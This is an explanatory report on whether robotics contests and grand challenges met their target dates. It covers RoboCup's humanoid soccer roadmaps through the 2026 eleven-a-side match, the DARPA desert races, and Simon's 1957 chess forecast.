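# Robotics contests as forecasts: have RoboCup, the DARPA challenges and similar goals been met on schedule?

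## What does it mean for a robotics contest to forecast progress?

A robotics contest is a public competition in which teams build robots for the same task and run them under the same rules. Some contests serve a *grand challenge*, which is a hard, clearly stated technical goal, often with a prize or a date, meant to draw many teams to one problem. Roboticists and governments have announced many of these since the 1990s. When a goal has a date, people readily take it as a prediction of what robots will be able to do by then. Enough of these dates have now passed to compare the goals with what happened, though whether the comparison is fair depends on the purpose of each date.

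The target dates of two well-known robotics goals were not judgements of how difficult the problems were. RoboCup, an international initiative that promotes robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) research through robot soccer, wants a team of humanoid robots (robots with a roughly human body that walk on two legs) to beat the World Cup winners by 2050. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, directs research for the US Department of Defense. In 2003 it offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a long stretch of desert in ten hours. No vehicle finished the first race, in March 2004, and a car from Stanford University won the second, nineteen months later. Stanford's win does not show that DARPA judged the difficulty well, and the outcome in 2050 will not show whether RoboCup did.

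### Aspirations, forecasts and deadlines

An *aspiration* is a date that someone picks to inspire effort, and RoboCup's organisers openly treat the 2050 match as one. RoboCup's *Objective* concedes that the goal "may sound overly ambitious" but argues that a distant and appealing target forces a series of technical breakthroughs. It justifies the fifty-year schedule by analogy, saying that about fifty years separated the Wright brothers' aircraft from the Apollo programme, and the first digital computers from a machine that beat the world chess champion. The first comparison is loose, since the Wrights flew in 1903 and Apollo 11 landed in 1969. The argument for 2050 also includes no evidence about robots themselves, such as how fast they run or how often they fall over, which an estimate of how long robot soccer would take would need.

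RoboCup's goal of a robot victory by 2050 is an aspiration, so missing it would not make it a false prediction. Critics can still fault an aspiration for attracting nobody, for being too vague to check, or for drawing researchers towards tricks that work only inside the contest. RoboCup can fairly be judged on the last of these, because it wants the technologies behind the goal to form a foundation for the next generation of industries. The statement does include one modest forecast, that the goal "will not be met in the near future", which has held up.

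A *forecast* gives a date by which its author expects something to happen. When it fails, the author's judgement is at fault, and readers can use the size and direction of the error to judge how far to trust the next forecast from the same person or method. The author's confidence also matters. If a milestone is not reached by 2020, an author who wrote that it *would* be was wrong, but one who gave it a 60 per cent chance has lost little credibility. Only a long run of such forecasts can show whether the percentages were accurate.

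A contest's *deadline* is the date on which its prize expires. Under DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* of April 2003, the agency would repeat the desert race roughly every year until somebody won or its authority from Congress ran out on 30 September 2007. That date came from the law that let DARPA award cash prizes for any technology with a possible military use, so it can hardly reflect an estimate of how long driverless vehicles would need. Stanford's win almost two years before the prize expired therefore does not show that anybody had been too pessimistic.

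When a prize expires without a winner, the sponsor may be at fault for offering too little money or time, the teams may be at fault, or the problem may have been harder than it looked. The sponsor may still be satisfied. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) called the first race a success, although the best vehicle got stuck at mile 7.4 of a 142-mile course. The agency had also wanted more people working on driverless vehicles, and 106 teams had applied. Calling the contest a success is therefore defensible, but it does not show whether a robot could cross the desert in March 2004.

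Some dates are harder to classify. In the law behind DARPA's interest in driverless vehicles, passed for fiscal year 2001, Congress set the armed forces a "goal" of making a third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA described that timeline as aggressive in its 2004 report, a word people don't usually use for a date they expect to meet. The target is probably best read as an aspiration, though a legislature can do more than a research community to achieve its aspirations.

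### What counts as reaching a goal

A *milestone* is an observable achievement that people can judge as reached or not reached by a given date. "Robots will be good at cooking by 2030" is too vague to qualify. "By the end of 2030 a robot will fry an egg in a kitchen it has never seen before" comes much closer, but it still needs a *resolution criterion*, a stated test for deciding whether the robot succeeded. The test would specify who picks the kitchen, how many attempts the robot gets, and whether a broken yolk counts. RoboCup's first intermediate goal was to build teams that "play reasonably well with modified rules", and two honest spectators could watch the same match and disagree about whether the teams had met it.

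DARPA's criterion was much tighter. The winner had to complete the route in the shortest time, and within ten hours. Even so, accounts of the 2005 race differ on how many vehicles succeeded. DARPA (2014), looking back after ten years, counted five that completed the course. DARPA (2006), its report to Congress, listed the same five finishers but put only four within the time limit. The fifth, a large truck named TerraMax, spent the night halted in the desert and averaged 10.2 miles per hour over 132 miles, or about thirteen hours of driving. Both counts are correct, because the first includes every vehicle that finished and the second only those that finished fast enough to be eligible to win.

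Many disputes about robot contests are about who was in control. *Full autonomy* means that the robot senses, decides and acts during the task with no human steering it, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it finds its way around chair legs. *Teleoperation* means that a person controls the robot from a distance, wholly or in part, as a child does with a radio-controlled car. Partial control is harder to classify. During the 2005 race, DARPA staff followed every vehicle with a wireless switch that could pause it and let it resume. The switch did not steer, so the vehicles still count as fully autonomous. If an operator had guided one of them around a single rock, it would have lost that status, even if it had driven the other 131 miles by itself. Congress used the phrase "unmanned remotely controlled technology" in its 2015 target, so a teleoperated vehicle could help to meet that target but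 was ineligible for the race the target had encouraged.

Winning a contest is also different from being useful. *Deployment* is the regular use of robots for real work or paying customers, outside a contest or demonstration. A mopping robot is in deployment when it cleans a supermarket every night, but not when it cleans a stand at a trade fair. The *deployment lag* is the time between a robot winning a contest and robots doing the same kind of work in deployment. If a robot wins a mopping contest in 2015 and supermarkets start relying on such robots in 2023, the lag is eight years.

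One reason to expect a lag is that a contest needs only one success. Of the 23 vehicles that started the 2005 race, 18 did not finish, but this did not matter to the contest because the prize was for the best vehicle. An army would not accept losing 18 of 23 supply trucks. DARPA wrote in its 2006 report that the race showed "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cover rugged ground at militarily useful speeds and distances, but acknowledged that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments, including close to people and in cities, remained a challenge.

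### Five verdicts, and how a change of rules can spoil them

Suppose that in 2020 the organisers of a trade fair set a goal that by the end of 2025 a robot will clear a restaurant table of twenty mixed dishes within ten minutes, without breaking any and without human help. There are five possible verdicts on such a goal.

| Verdict | When it applies | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Met on time | A robot passes the stated test by the date, with less than a year to spare | A robot clears the table in June 2025 |
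| Met early | A robot passes the test a year or more before the date | A robot clears it in 2022 |
| Met late | A robot passes the test after the date | A robot clears it in the summer of 2026 |
| Missed | The date has passed and no robot has passed the test | By late 2026 no robot has cleared it |
| Changed before it fell due | Someone alters the test or the date beforehand, so that the original goal never gets its trial | The organisers rewrite the rules in 2024 |

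This report does not yet judge goals whose dates are still in the future, such as RoboCup's. A verdict of "missed" is always provisional, because a robot may pass the test later and turn the miss into a late success. The verdicts only compare an achievement with a date. Who deserves blame for a miss is a separate question that depends on whether the date was an aspiration, a forecast or a deadline.

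The last row of the table needs the most attention. Suppose that by 2024 the best robot at the fair clears six dishes before it drops one. The organisers, who want a good show, switch to plastic plates of a single size, extend the time to twenty minutes and let an operator take over whenever the robot gets stuck. In 2025 a robot clears all twenty, and the fair announces that it has reached its goal on schedule. That may be true under the new rules, but the robot would have failed on three counts under the old ones. A reader who sees only the original date and the final headline will wrongly record the goal as met.

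Real contests often change their rules, mostly for decent reasons. DARPA let its chief judge alter the rules whenever he saw fit, partly to keep out entries that might win the money without showing what the military wanted, such as an enormous machine that drives straight ahead and crushes everything in its path. DARPA's *Rules*, an earlier version, mentioned a time limit without specifying it, and the April 2003 version set it at ten hours. The April version also gave the route as Los Angeles to Las Vegas, but the race ran from Barstow to Primm. The Register (2004) reported that competitors had found the rules clear until DARPA began changing them late in 2003, when many last-minute entries led the agency to cap the field at around 25 teams.

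The cap mattered a lot to the teams it excluded, but it did not make the desert easier to cross. The central test, ten hours with nobody steering, stayed the same from April 2003 until Stanford's car passed it. The 2005 course was ten miles shorter than the first, but that explains little of the success, because no vehicle had previously got beyond mile 7.4. The goal of the desert race was met before the prize expired.

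RoboCup's technical committees review the rules every year, with the stated aim of bringing the game closer to the real world. If the changes make the game harder, a team that scores as many goals as it did the year before may have improved considerably, and comparing scores across years would understate progress.

### The computer-chess precedent

The best-documented forecast with a deadline about machines in competition concerns chess. On 14 November 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a talk, prepared with his colleague Allen Newell, to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The society's journal published it as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes in full. He predicted that a digital computer would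 be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, that a computer would write music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

These were forecasts in the strict sense. Simon said he was willing to make them because of recent developments and the speed of research. In chess, those developments were slight. By his own account, several computers at the time were programmed with "the rudiments" of the game. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print within months, and Simon and Newell's *Reply* (1958) sums up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

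No computer had become world chess champion by November 1967. In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin established a $100,000 prize for the first program to defeat a reigning world champion (Peterson 1997, *Silicon Champions of the Game*). Deep Thought won the Fredkin Intermediate Prize in 1989 as the first machine to play at grandmaster level, according to the Computer History Museum's *Embedding Software in Hardware*. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. Its three principal builders shared Fredkin's $100,000 prize that summer (Los Angeles Times, *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*).

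Simon and Newell had allowed ten years, but chess took thirty-nine and a half. The right verdict on their forecast was "missed" from late 1967 until the spring of 1997, and has been "met late" since then. Even "met late" is open to objection, because Deep Blue won a match against the champion but never held the title. The forecast's exception for rules barring computers probably covers this, but Fredkin's criterion was better because it required only a win.

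Experts have also underestimated chess computers. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Yasser Seirawan, a leading American grandmaster, admitted that he had expected Kasparov to win quite easily, though he thought a human defeat inevitable by 2007 or so. His forecast was too cautious because the machine was already good enough to win, whereas an earlier forecast of the same milestone had been some thirty years too hopeful.

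Simon never recanted his four predictions. In Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email exchange, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again. That assessment is hard to accept, because the ten-year deadline was the most checkable part of the chess prediction. He had a point that a computer would beat the champion, but he was badly wrong about when. Calling the prediction a success despite the missed deadline turns a forecast into an aspiration after its date has passed.

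How much of this applies to robots is uncertain. RoboCup's founders stressed that a soccer robot has to act in real time on incomplete sensor readings, while a chess player can see the whole position and it doesn't change while the player thinks. Simon himself, writing with Toshinori Munakata after the Kasparov match, thought computers were still far behind people in complex everyday environments. Chess also had a rating scale that measured each program's strength year by year, and RoboCup has stated that much of chess's value as a research problem came from this clear measure of progress.

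RoboCup took its fifty-year timescale from chess, where roughly fifty years passed between the first digital computers and Deep Blue. A deadline based on Simon and Newell's 1957 forecast for chess would have been ten years.

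## Has robot soccer kept to the schedules it set on the way to 2050?

Robot soccer kept up with its plans until about 2015, fell far behind the targets for 2020 and 2025, and caught up with a few of them in 2026. RoboCup's committees have published several plans for the years before 2050, and many of the targets are easy to check, such as the length of the field, the number of robots on it and the minutes in each half.

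### The goal and the argument for fifty years

RoboCup's full goal is stricter than the usual summary. It calls for a team of "fully autonomous humanoid robot soccer players" to beat the most recent World Cup winner under FIFA's official rules by the middle of the century. Remote-controlled robots would not qualify, nor would a win on a small indoor field.

Some of the test is still unsettled. Burkhard, Asada and colleagues (2004), in *RoboCup*, report on a workshop that RoboCup's executive committee held in October 2003, where it was an open question whether the robots may exchange radio messages during the match. FIFA's rules also put no limit on the size of a player. The committee that wrote the RoboCup Humanoid League's *Roadmap from 2022 to 2050* (2022) thinks it inevitable that somebody will have to add one for robots. (The Humanoid League is RoboCup's competition for two-legged robots.)

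RoboCup's founders justified the fifty-year schedule by comparing it with the progress of other technologies. The RoboCup Federation's *Media* page states that "50 years is enough" and cites genetics as well as the aircraft and the chess computer. Watson and Crick identified the structure of DNA in 1953, and biologists had sequenced the human genome by 2001.

This argument is weak even on its own terms. The Moon landing came 66 years after the Wrights' flight, and 66 years after the first RoboCup in 1997 is 2063. A bigger problem is that the founders picked examples that had already succeeded. Physicists have been trying to build a commercial fusion power station since the 1950s and still have none, so a list that included fusion would look much less encouraging. The examples show that engineers have sometimes solved a very hard problem in about half a century, but not how often. Manuela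 Veloso, who helped set the goal, wrote in the workshop report that it was an "audacious challenge" and not an exact scientific goal, so it may be unfair to ask more of the argument.

### The plans of 2002 and 2003

Detailed planning began soon after the first contests. In *The road to RoboCup 2050*, Burkhard, Duhaut and colleagues (2002) asked how close researchers were to the goal and what they still had to do. At about the same time, Bonarini collected goals for a league of wheeled robots in *Road Map for Middle-Size League*. The robots were to play 40-minute matches within five to ten years, and to play outdoors and stop communicating electronically within ten to twenty. The league was to move its technology to humanoids in twenty to forty years.

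The second of these periods, counted from 2002, ended in 2022, and the wheeled robots have not moved outdoors. RoboCup MSL (2025) was still scheduling changes to the lighting and playing surface in its plan for the years to 2030, and had put off a larger field because organisers have trouble providing one at the event. Half of the plan's ten entries for 2030 are question marks, which stand for decisions the league has yet to make.

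The workshop of October 2003 set firmer dates for the Humanoid League, then a year old, which was to hold one-on-one matches in 2005 and two-on-two matches in 2007. According to *Humanoid Robots in Soccer* (Gerndt, Seifert and colleagues, 2015), two-on-two matches became the main tournament for the smallest robots in 2005, so the league met the second milestone two years early.

The workshop also agreed to merge the Small Size and Middle Size leagues by 2006. The leagues missed that target, and the Small Size League still has its own rulebook for 2026. A merger required only agreement, not better robots, but agreement may have been hard to reach. Burkhard and colleagues record that only 8 of the 24 Small Size teams did well year after year. Only those eight could have coped with a larger field and with cameras on the robots. A higher standard would have suited the best teams but shut out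 many of the others. The Humanoid League had the same conflict over its smallest robots some fifteen years later.

The committee was too hopeful about running. In 2003 it was considering true dynamic walking, running and jumping for "the near future". More than sixteen years later, the RoboCup Humanoid League's *Roadmap from 2020 to 2050* (2020) described the league's robots as unable to run.

The workshop's organisers had also sent participants a questionnaire, and the longer forecasts in the answers are harder to fault. Participants expected that robots would see well enough to cope with outdoor fields and unpredictable lighting in 10 to 20 years, or between 2013 and 2023. Paetzel and Hofer (2019), in *The RoboCup Humanoid League on the Road to 2050*, report that humanoid teams scored goals in natural light in 2019, the first year the league tried it, though this was still some way from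 playing outdoors. Participants gave 15, 20 or even 30 years for sturdy humanoid hardware that can move on outdoor ground and handle a ball as people do, so the longest of these forecasts runs to 2033.

### From penalty kicks to four a side

The first humanoid contest, at Fukuoka in Japan in 2002, involved very little soccer. A dozen university teams brought robots between 20 and 180 cm tall, which balanced on one leg, took penalty kicks and gave free demonstrations. Gerndt and colleagues note that many of the robots needed a remote control or a cable because they could not carry enough computing power or battery. Scientific American's *Human-Free Kick* (2002) describes a striker that approached the ball "step by agonizingly slow step" and nudged it just over the line, past a goalkeeper that had wobbled out to narrow the angle.

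The league progressed quickly over the next few years. By 2004 every robot acted autonomously. The smallest class, KidSize, moved to two-a-side matches in 2005 and three-a-side in 2008. The organisers also began to remove aids. They banned laser rangefinders and cameras that see in every direction, because they wanted the robots to have human-like senses. They also removed the landmark poles around the field and, in 2010, the special lighting.

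Bigger robots lagged behind. In 2010, those over 130 cm were still competing in a dribbling and kicking contest with one striker and one goalkeeper. A fall could wreck them, and some weighed more than 40 kg, which made them dangerous to people nearby.

It is hard to say how much the robots improved in these years. Gerndt and colleagues compared the average number of goals per game with changes in the rules. They expected scores to rise as the teams improved and to drop whenever the organisers made the game harder, but found only a weak relation. In 2013, for example, the organisers made both goals yellow, so that robots could no longer tell the two ends of the field apart by colour, but the KidSize average hardly fell. Gerndt and colleagues suspect that own goals made up the difference, but nobody had counted them.

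At the end of the 2013 tournament, RoboCup's trustees complained that all the leagues were making only incremental improvements instead of aiming for the 2050 goal. In response, the Humanoid League raised the maximum robot height in its KidSize class by half for 2014, to 90 cm, more than doubled the area of the field, to 9 by 6 metres, and increased the teams to four robots. Within a year, its technical committee also drew up a schedule that ran to 2040.

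### The 2014 roadmap against the record

RoboCup's *Humanoid League Proposed Roadmap* (2014) sets a minimum robot height, a field length, a team size and the length of a half for every fifth year, along with skills for the robots to learn. Organisers can change most of these just by deciding to, so the table below counts a target as met only if robots have played under it. The table leaves out 2035, when the robots are supposed to face junior champion teams on a 70-metre field.

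| Year | Targets | What the league had | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Robots at least 40 cm tall; 10 m field; 4 players; 10-minute halves; artificial turf, white goals, a mostly white full-size ball; coordinated passing | 9 m field; 4 players; 10-minute halves; turf, white goals and a mostly white ball, but a small one in KidSize | Met on time, apart from the field length and the KidSize ball; passing not judged |
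| 2020 | At least 60 cm; 20 m; 6 players; 20-minute halves; a single size class; running | In 2019: robots from 40 cm; 9 m field with 4 players for the smallest class, 14 m with 2 for the largest; three classes; no running | Missed. Field length and team size met late, in 2026 |
| 2025 | At least 80 cm; 30 m; 6 players; 25-minute halves; jumping and heading | 14 m field for the largest robots; 3 players in their class and 5 in the middle class | Missed. Team size met late, in 2026 |
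| 2030 | At least 100 cm; 50 m; 8 players; 30-minute halves; competitive games against amateur people | In 2026: fields of up to 22 m; matches of 20 to 30 minutes in all | Not yet due |
| 2040 | At least 140 cm; 90 to 120 m; 11 players; 45-minute halves; outdoors on grass under full FIFA rules, against people | In 2026: exhibition matches with 11 players on fields of up to 22 m | Not yet due |

The success of 2015 deserves little weight because the committee wrote that year's targets only a year ahead, when it already knew roughly which rules it would adopt. The 2020 targets were the first real test of the roadmap, and the league missed all of them.

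The Covid-19 pandemic does not explain the miss in 2020, although it complicates the verdict because the league held no in-person contest that year or the next. The RoboCup Humanoid League's draft of January 2020 shows that, before the pandemic intervened, the organisers planned to reduce three size classes to two that summer, where the roadmap had called for one, and planned no 20-metre field. "Missed" also seems a fairer verdict than "changed before it fell due". The committee had begun to draft a replacement for the roadmap in 2019, but that year's robots would have failed the original test on every count.

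Robots in TeenSize, the middle size class, were getting shorter, although the roadmap relied on a steady increase in height. The class was meant to help teams move up from small robots to large ones. Five TeenSize teams had robots taller than 90 cm in 2017, one did in 2018, and none did in 2019.

RoboCup Asia-Pacific (2025) lists three-a-side matches for AdultSize robots, the largest class, and five-a-side for TeenSize at its Beijing event in August 2025. The RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *Newsletter #2*, which compares the old fields with those for 2026, gives the length of the old AdultSize field as 14 metres. Some of the best teams' robots cannot yet head the ball. The Bremen team B-Human won every tournament it entered in 2026, but *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) lists tracking and playing flying balls as future work.

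In the roadmap, field length rises by 10 metres every five years until 2025, then by 20 metres every five years until it reaches a full-size pitch in 2040. The committee probably started from the pitch it needed and spread the growth over the years available. Targets set this way show how fast robot soccer would have to advance to be ready for 2050, but they don't look like forecasts, because they include no estimate of how fast it was advancing.

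### Why the league gave up fixed dates

The 2020 and 2022 drafts rejected a long-term schedule mainly on the grounds that robotics research advances through breakthroughs and not in a straight line. Some of the planned changes had also proved impractical. The roadmap would have abolished KidSize in 2020, but in 2019 that class still attracted more applications than the two larger classes together, so the league would have lost most of its teams by dropping it. According to the drafts, the old roadmap had also not made clear which research problem lay behind each missing skill.

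Their alternative ties each rule change to measured performance. They proposed enlarging a field once robots can cross it in 20 seconds and kick the ball half its length. On the 14-metre AdultSize field, that means moving at 0.7 metres per second and kicking the ball 7 metres. When at least three teams exceed both figures, the league would announce a 21-metre field with three players a side and give everyone two years to prepare. The last step, from a 65-metre field to a full pitch of 105 by 70 metres with eleven players a side, requires a speed of 3.25 metres per second, roughly a human jogging pace, and a kick of 32.5 metres.

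The length of a match would depend on how long a robot can play before a person has to step in, which the committee named the "Don't Mess Up Period". In the two smaller classes, halves would grow to 15 minutes when the average period passed 5 minutes, and to 45 minutes when it passed 15.

A plan without dates suits the organisers because it cannot fall behind, but it makes progress towards 2050 harder to judge. The measurements could make up for much of this. If the RoboCup Humanoid League recorded walking speed, kicking distance and human interventions every year, as the 2022 draft proposes, robot soccer would have something like the rating scale that made progress in computer chess easy to follow. According to the draft, the league would introduce the measurements only gradually, because somebody has to write the software and check the video by hand.

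### Bought robots and learned walking

The jump the drafts had allowed for came largely from outside the league. In its first years the league wanted teams to build their own robots, so it marked down those that used commercial ones by 20 per cent. The league became more accepting as good robots came on the market. A small Korean model, the DARwIn-OP, went on sale in 2011, and by 2014 half the teams applying for KidSize used it or had based their own robot on it.

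Larger robots remained a problem. The motors that teams could afford were weak for their weight, and a running robot would have damaged its gearboxes each time it landed. The committee wrote in both drafts that "it is hard to see how these robots will ever be able to run". It was judging the hardware that most teams then owned, which many teams replaced within a few years.

The replacement came mainly from Booster Robotics, whose T1 and K1 humanoids reached the contests in 2025. Tsinghua University won that year's AdultSize title with the T1 (China Daily, 2025), beating China Agricultural University 5–3 in the final (CGTN, *Two Chinese teams sweep 1-2 in adult size at Robo Cup Humanoid*, 2025). In July, HTWK Leipzig won the KidSize final 11–0, although its students had worked with Booster's robots only since April (HTWK Leipzig, 2025). Teams that buy their robots can skip most of the work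 of developing them. Ten years earlier, Gerndt and colleagues had estimated that a new generation of robots takes three to five years to develop and mature, which left room for seven to twelve generations before 2050.

For 2026, RoboCup merged the Humanoid League with the Standard Platform League, in which every team had used the same small robot, the NAO. The new Humanoid Soccer League has three divisions, for robots of up to 110, 125 and 190 cm. The organisers no longer discouraged commercial robots. In their call for teams, the RoboCup Federation's *Humanoid Soccer League* (2026), they offered a pool of Booster robots to borrow.

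The number of teams competing with the largest robots rose from 4 in 2025 to 22 in 2026. UT Austin (2026), which finished fourth, links the growth to the merger and to the number of teams using the T1. Both probably mattered, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. Some of the 22 were experienced NAO teams that needed a new division after the merger, including UT Austin, a Standard Platform champion in 2012. Booster Robotics (2026) claims that 38 of 59 teams used its robots and that these teams won all three divisions. The company has an interest in the figures, but DFKI's *Germany's Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen's Robots Are World Champions* (2026) confirms that all 16 teams in the Middle Division used Booster's K1.

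Teams also changed how they develop a robot's gait. They used to design it largely by hand, with a mathematical model of the robot's balance. By 2026 every team in the Middle Division used movements trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out many variations, usually in simulation, and keeps those that score highest. DFKI reports that many teams used the movements supplied by the manufacturer. The Bremen team, B-Human, trained its own for walking, kicking and getting up after a fall. Hasselbring and colleagues give its top walking speed as 2 metres per second. That is faster than the 2022 draft required for the next enlargement of the KidSize field (0.45 metres per second) or for an AdultSize field 43 metres long (1.6 metres per second). The draft also required long kicks, and at least three teams had to meet both the speed and kicking requirements.

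The results do not suggest that three teams were that good. B-Human won its eight matches at RoboCup 2026 by a total of 73 goals to 3, but weak opponents contributed to that margin as much as its own robots did. In the Large Division, UT Austin found that its robots had trouble locating the ball on a field bigger than the one at home. The robots also took so long to line up a shot that defenders had time to block it, and at free kicks they sometimes tried to pass when no teammate was on the field. Most of these are faults in software written for different conditions, and the better hardware made them easier to see.

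### Eleven against eleven

On 5 July 2026, at RoboCup in Incheon, South Korea, B-Human beat HTWK Robots from Leipzig 4–0 in the first match between two teams of eleven humanoid robots. The organisers had not counted on this match, because in January they thought the event was unlikely to have a large field, according to the RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026).

The RoboCup Federation's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) announced the match as the first between "two full-sized humanoid robot teams". The phrase is accurate about the number of players but misleading about the field, the robots and the length of the match. The largest field in the rules measures 22 by 14 metres, according to Hasselbring and colleagues. The full pitch in the league's 2022 draft is 24 times as large. The robots belonged to the Middle Division, so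 none could be taller than 125 cm. The match, played after the official competition, lasted only one half, according to DFKI.

The match had the number of players the league had planned for 2040, fourteen years early, but its field length fell between the targets for 2020 and 2025. If the half lasted the usual ten minutes, its duration was no more than the league had planned for 2015. The roadmap's targets for each year were meant to be met together, and a team of eleven is much easier to achieve when no robot has to run 90 metres or play for 45 minutes.

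It was still a technical advance, partly because coordinating eleven robots is harder than coordinating five. B-Human's robots continually assign themselves positions so that the longest distance any robot has to walk is as short as possible. Their old program checked every possible assignment. With six field players there are 720 of these, but with ten there are more than 3.6 million, and a desktop computer needed about 150 milliseconds to find the best one. The robots update their decisions 60 times a second, which leaves less than 17 milliseconds for each update. Hasselbring and colleagues solved the problem with a method developed for simulated robot soccer that is about 7,000 times faster. Bonarini had hoped that humanoids would eventually use technology developed for wheeled robots, and they now similarly use software from the simulation and Small Size leagues.

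The 2026 rules made coordination easier in one respect by allowing each team to send 12,000 radio messages per match, ten times as many as in the last years of the Standard Platform League. B-Human's robots use these messages to share their positions and vote on tactics. Human players have no radio link, and if the organisers of the 2050 match forbid radio, the robots will have to coordinate by watching and listening to one another.

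Later in 2026, B-Human played another eleven-a-side exhibition, as well as regular five-a-side matches on the larger field. The organisers next plan to raise the size limits of the Small Division and eventually to replace the three divisions with two. According to the RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League, robots in one division would be fit to play with children up to the age of ten, and those in the other could compete with teenagers and adults. The organisers have not given a year for this.

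## How far are today's soccer robots from a match against the World Cup winners?

The best humanoid soccer robots of 2026 usually play for 20 minutes on a field less than a twentieth the area of a professional pitch, and they move no faster than a slow jog. They do not yet track balls in the air, and a hard tackle could injure a human opponent. People played the winning humanoid team at RoboCup 2025 and beat it. RoboCup has not decided which advantages the robots may use in the 2050 match, and its choice could move the date of a robot victory by years.

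### The gap, dimension by dimension

Most of the robot figures below are B-Human's, from Hasselbring and colleagues. The pitch size and kicking distance in the third column come from the RoboCup Humanoid League's 2022 draft roadmap.

| | Robots in 2026 | Professional match | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 54 to 308 m² | About 7,350 m² | Seeing a distant ball; energy |
| Playing time | Usually 20 minutes, sometimes 30 | 90 minutes | Batteries and motors |
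| Size | Up to 125 cm (Middle Division) or 190 cm (Large Division) | Adult height, often 70 to 85 kg | Light, powerful motors |
| Speed | Up to 2 metres per second | Around 9 metres per second in a sprint | Motors and control of movement |
| Kick | Several strengths; B-Human gives no distances | 32.5 metres needed before the move to a full pitch | Motors and balance |
| Balls in the air | Future work for B-Human | Throughout the match | Perception |
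| Falls and contact | Robots get up by themselves | Tackles and collisions | Hardware and judgement |
| Surface | Artificial turf | Outdoor grass in any weather | Balance and perception |

Engineers can already build a robot the size of a footballer. *The human in the loop Perspectives and challenges for RoboCup 2050* (Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2024) lists several, including LOLA from the Technical University of Munich, which is 180 cm tall and weighs 60 kg. Making such a robot play like a footballer is harder, because electric motors deliver much less torque for their weight than human muscle does. Hydraulic drives are stronger, but most universities cannot afford to develop them.

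Honda's ASIMO, at 9 km/h (2.5 metres per second), was the fastest motor-driven humanoid that Rossi and colleagues knew of. Racing humanoids have since gone much faster, but they do not have to kick while running or turn to chase a loose ball. B-Human's robots turn at up to 120 degrees per second, so they need at least a second and a half to turn around.

The robots' stamina has hardly changed. In 2015 Gerndt and colleagues blamed weak batteries and heavy motors for limiting matches to two ten-minute halves, and matches still usually last 20 minutes. Batteries may no longer be the only reason, since B-Human also played 30-minute matches at the World Humanoid Robot Games in 2026.

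Balls in the air are mainly a problem of perception. Most humanoid soccer robots estimate distance by assuming that the ball is on the same flat ground as their feet, so a ball lower in the picture must be closer. If a camera 90 cm above the turf sees a ball 5 degrees below the horizontal, the ball is about 10 metres away if it is on the ground, but less than 5 metres away if it is half a metre up. A robot that assumes the higher ball is on the ground will wait for it in the wrong place. Rossi and colleagues expect robots to need two cameras for nearby balls and a different method for distant ones, because two cameras a few centimetres apart have almost the same view of anything far away.

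Seen from the opposite corner of a full pitch, the ball would look about a fifth as wide as it does across the largest field of 2026. *(A) VISION FOR 2050*, a position paper from about 2008, predicted that the vision system for a match between people and robots could be ready within a decade. It argued that the basic techniques existed and that the main difficulty was making them robust. To test this, the researchers put a camera and a motion sensor on a human player's helmet and tried to use software to extract everything a robot in that position would need to know. Robustness did prove to be the main difficulty, but the system was not ready within a decade.

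Falls have become less of a problem. In 2024, Rossi and colleagues described human-sized soccer robots as so fragile that a handler had to walk behind to catch them if they fell. Alessandra Rossi, a RoboCup trustee, told Robohub in *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) that the largest robots no longer had a handler each at the 2025 contest.

Contact with people remains dangerous. Rossi and colleagues calculated the force of a collision with a wheeled robot from the Middle Size League, which may weigh 40 kg and can reach 4 metres per second. If the robot hits a person and stops in a hundredth of a second, the average force is 40 × 4 ÷ 0.01, or 16,000 newtons, about the weight of a car. A soft cover that made the stop last a tenth of a second would cut this to 1,600 newtons. Footballers run into each other with similar momentum, but their flesh and bending joints spread the impact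 over a longer time. Most humanoids in the 2022 draft have stiff aluminium or carbon-fibre frames that don't spread the impact in this way.

The gap is probably smallest in teamwork. The B-Human team can coordinate eleven robots. Its members estimate from recordings that each robot usually locates itself to within about 10 cm, but they have not checked this against an external tracking system. The robots are much weaker at dealing with opponents. Each one tracks only the opponents it has detected recently and does not share this information with its teammates. Defending overall is still poor. B-Human scored 1.24 goals per minute at RoboCup 2026, a rate that would produce 112 goals in a professional match.

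### Matches between robots and people

The longest series of matches against people involves wheeled robots, which do not have to balance. Every year the new champions of the Middle Size League play a team of RoboCup trustees. According to a March 2024 paper by Rossi and colleagues, the robots scored their first goal in 2014 and several more after that, but the trustees had won every match up to then.

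theScore's *Robots are coming for all of our sports* (2019) describes that year's match in Sydney, in which five RoboCup trustees, scientists in dress shirts, beat the robots 4–1. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who was then RoboCup's president, scored all four goals. The robots scored after a long pass from a defender to a striker, and had a second goal disallowed when a replay showed that the ball had not fully crossed the line. Stone said that the match gets a little harder every year, and joked that they couldn't tell whether the robots were improving or the trustees themselves were getting older. This weakens the series as a measure of progress, because the human team changes too. The trustees also had an advantage unrelated to soccer skill, because the main camera on most of these robots points up at a curved mirror and cannot see anything above the robot's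 own height of 80 cm. That hides most of an adult and any high ball.

In 2022 the Middle Size League began letting a person replace one robot on a team. Under the rule, the team is liable for any injury to that person. Rossi and colleagues doubt that liability can always rest with one side, because a robot might play too roughly and the law differs between host countries.

In 2025, people played a match in Brazil against that year's winning humanoid team. Rossi, who took part, told Robohub that the people "naturally" won but that the robots were "surprisingly fast". She did not give the score.

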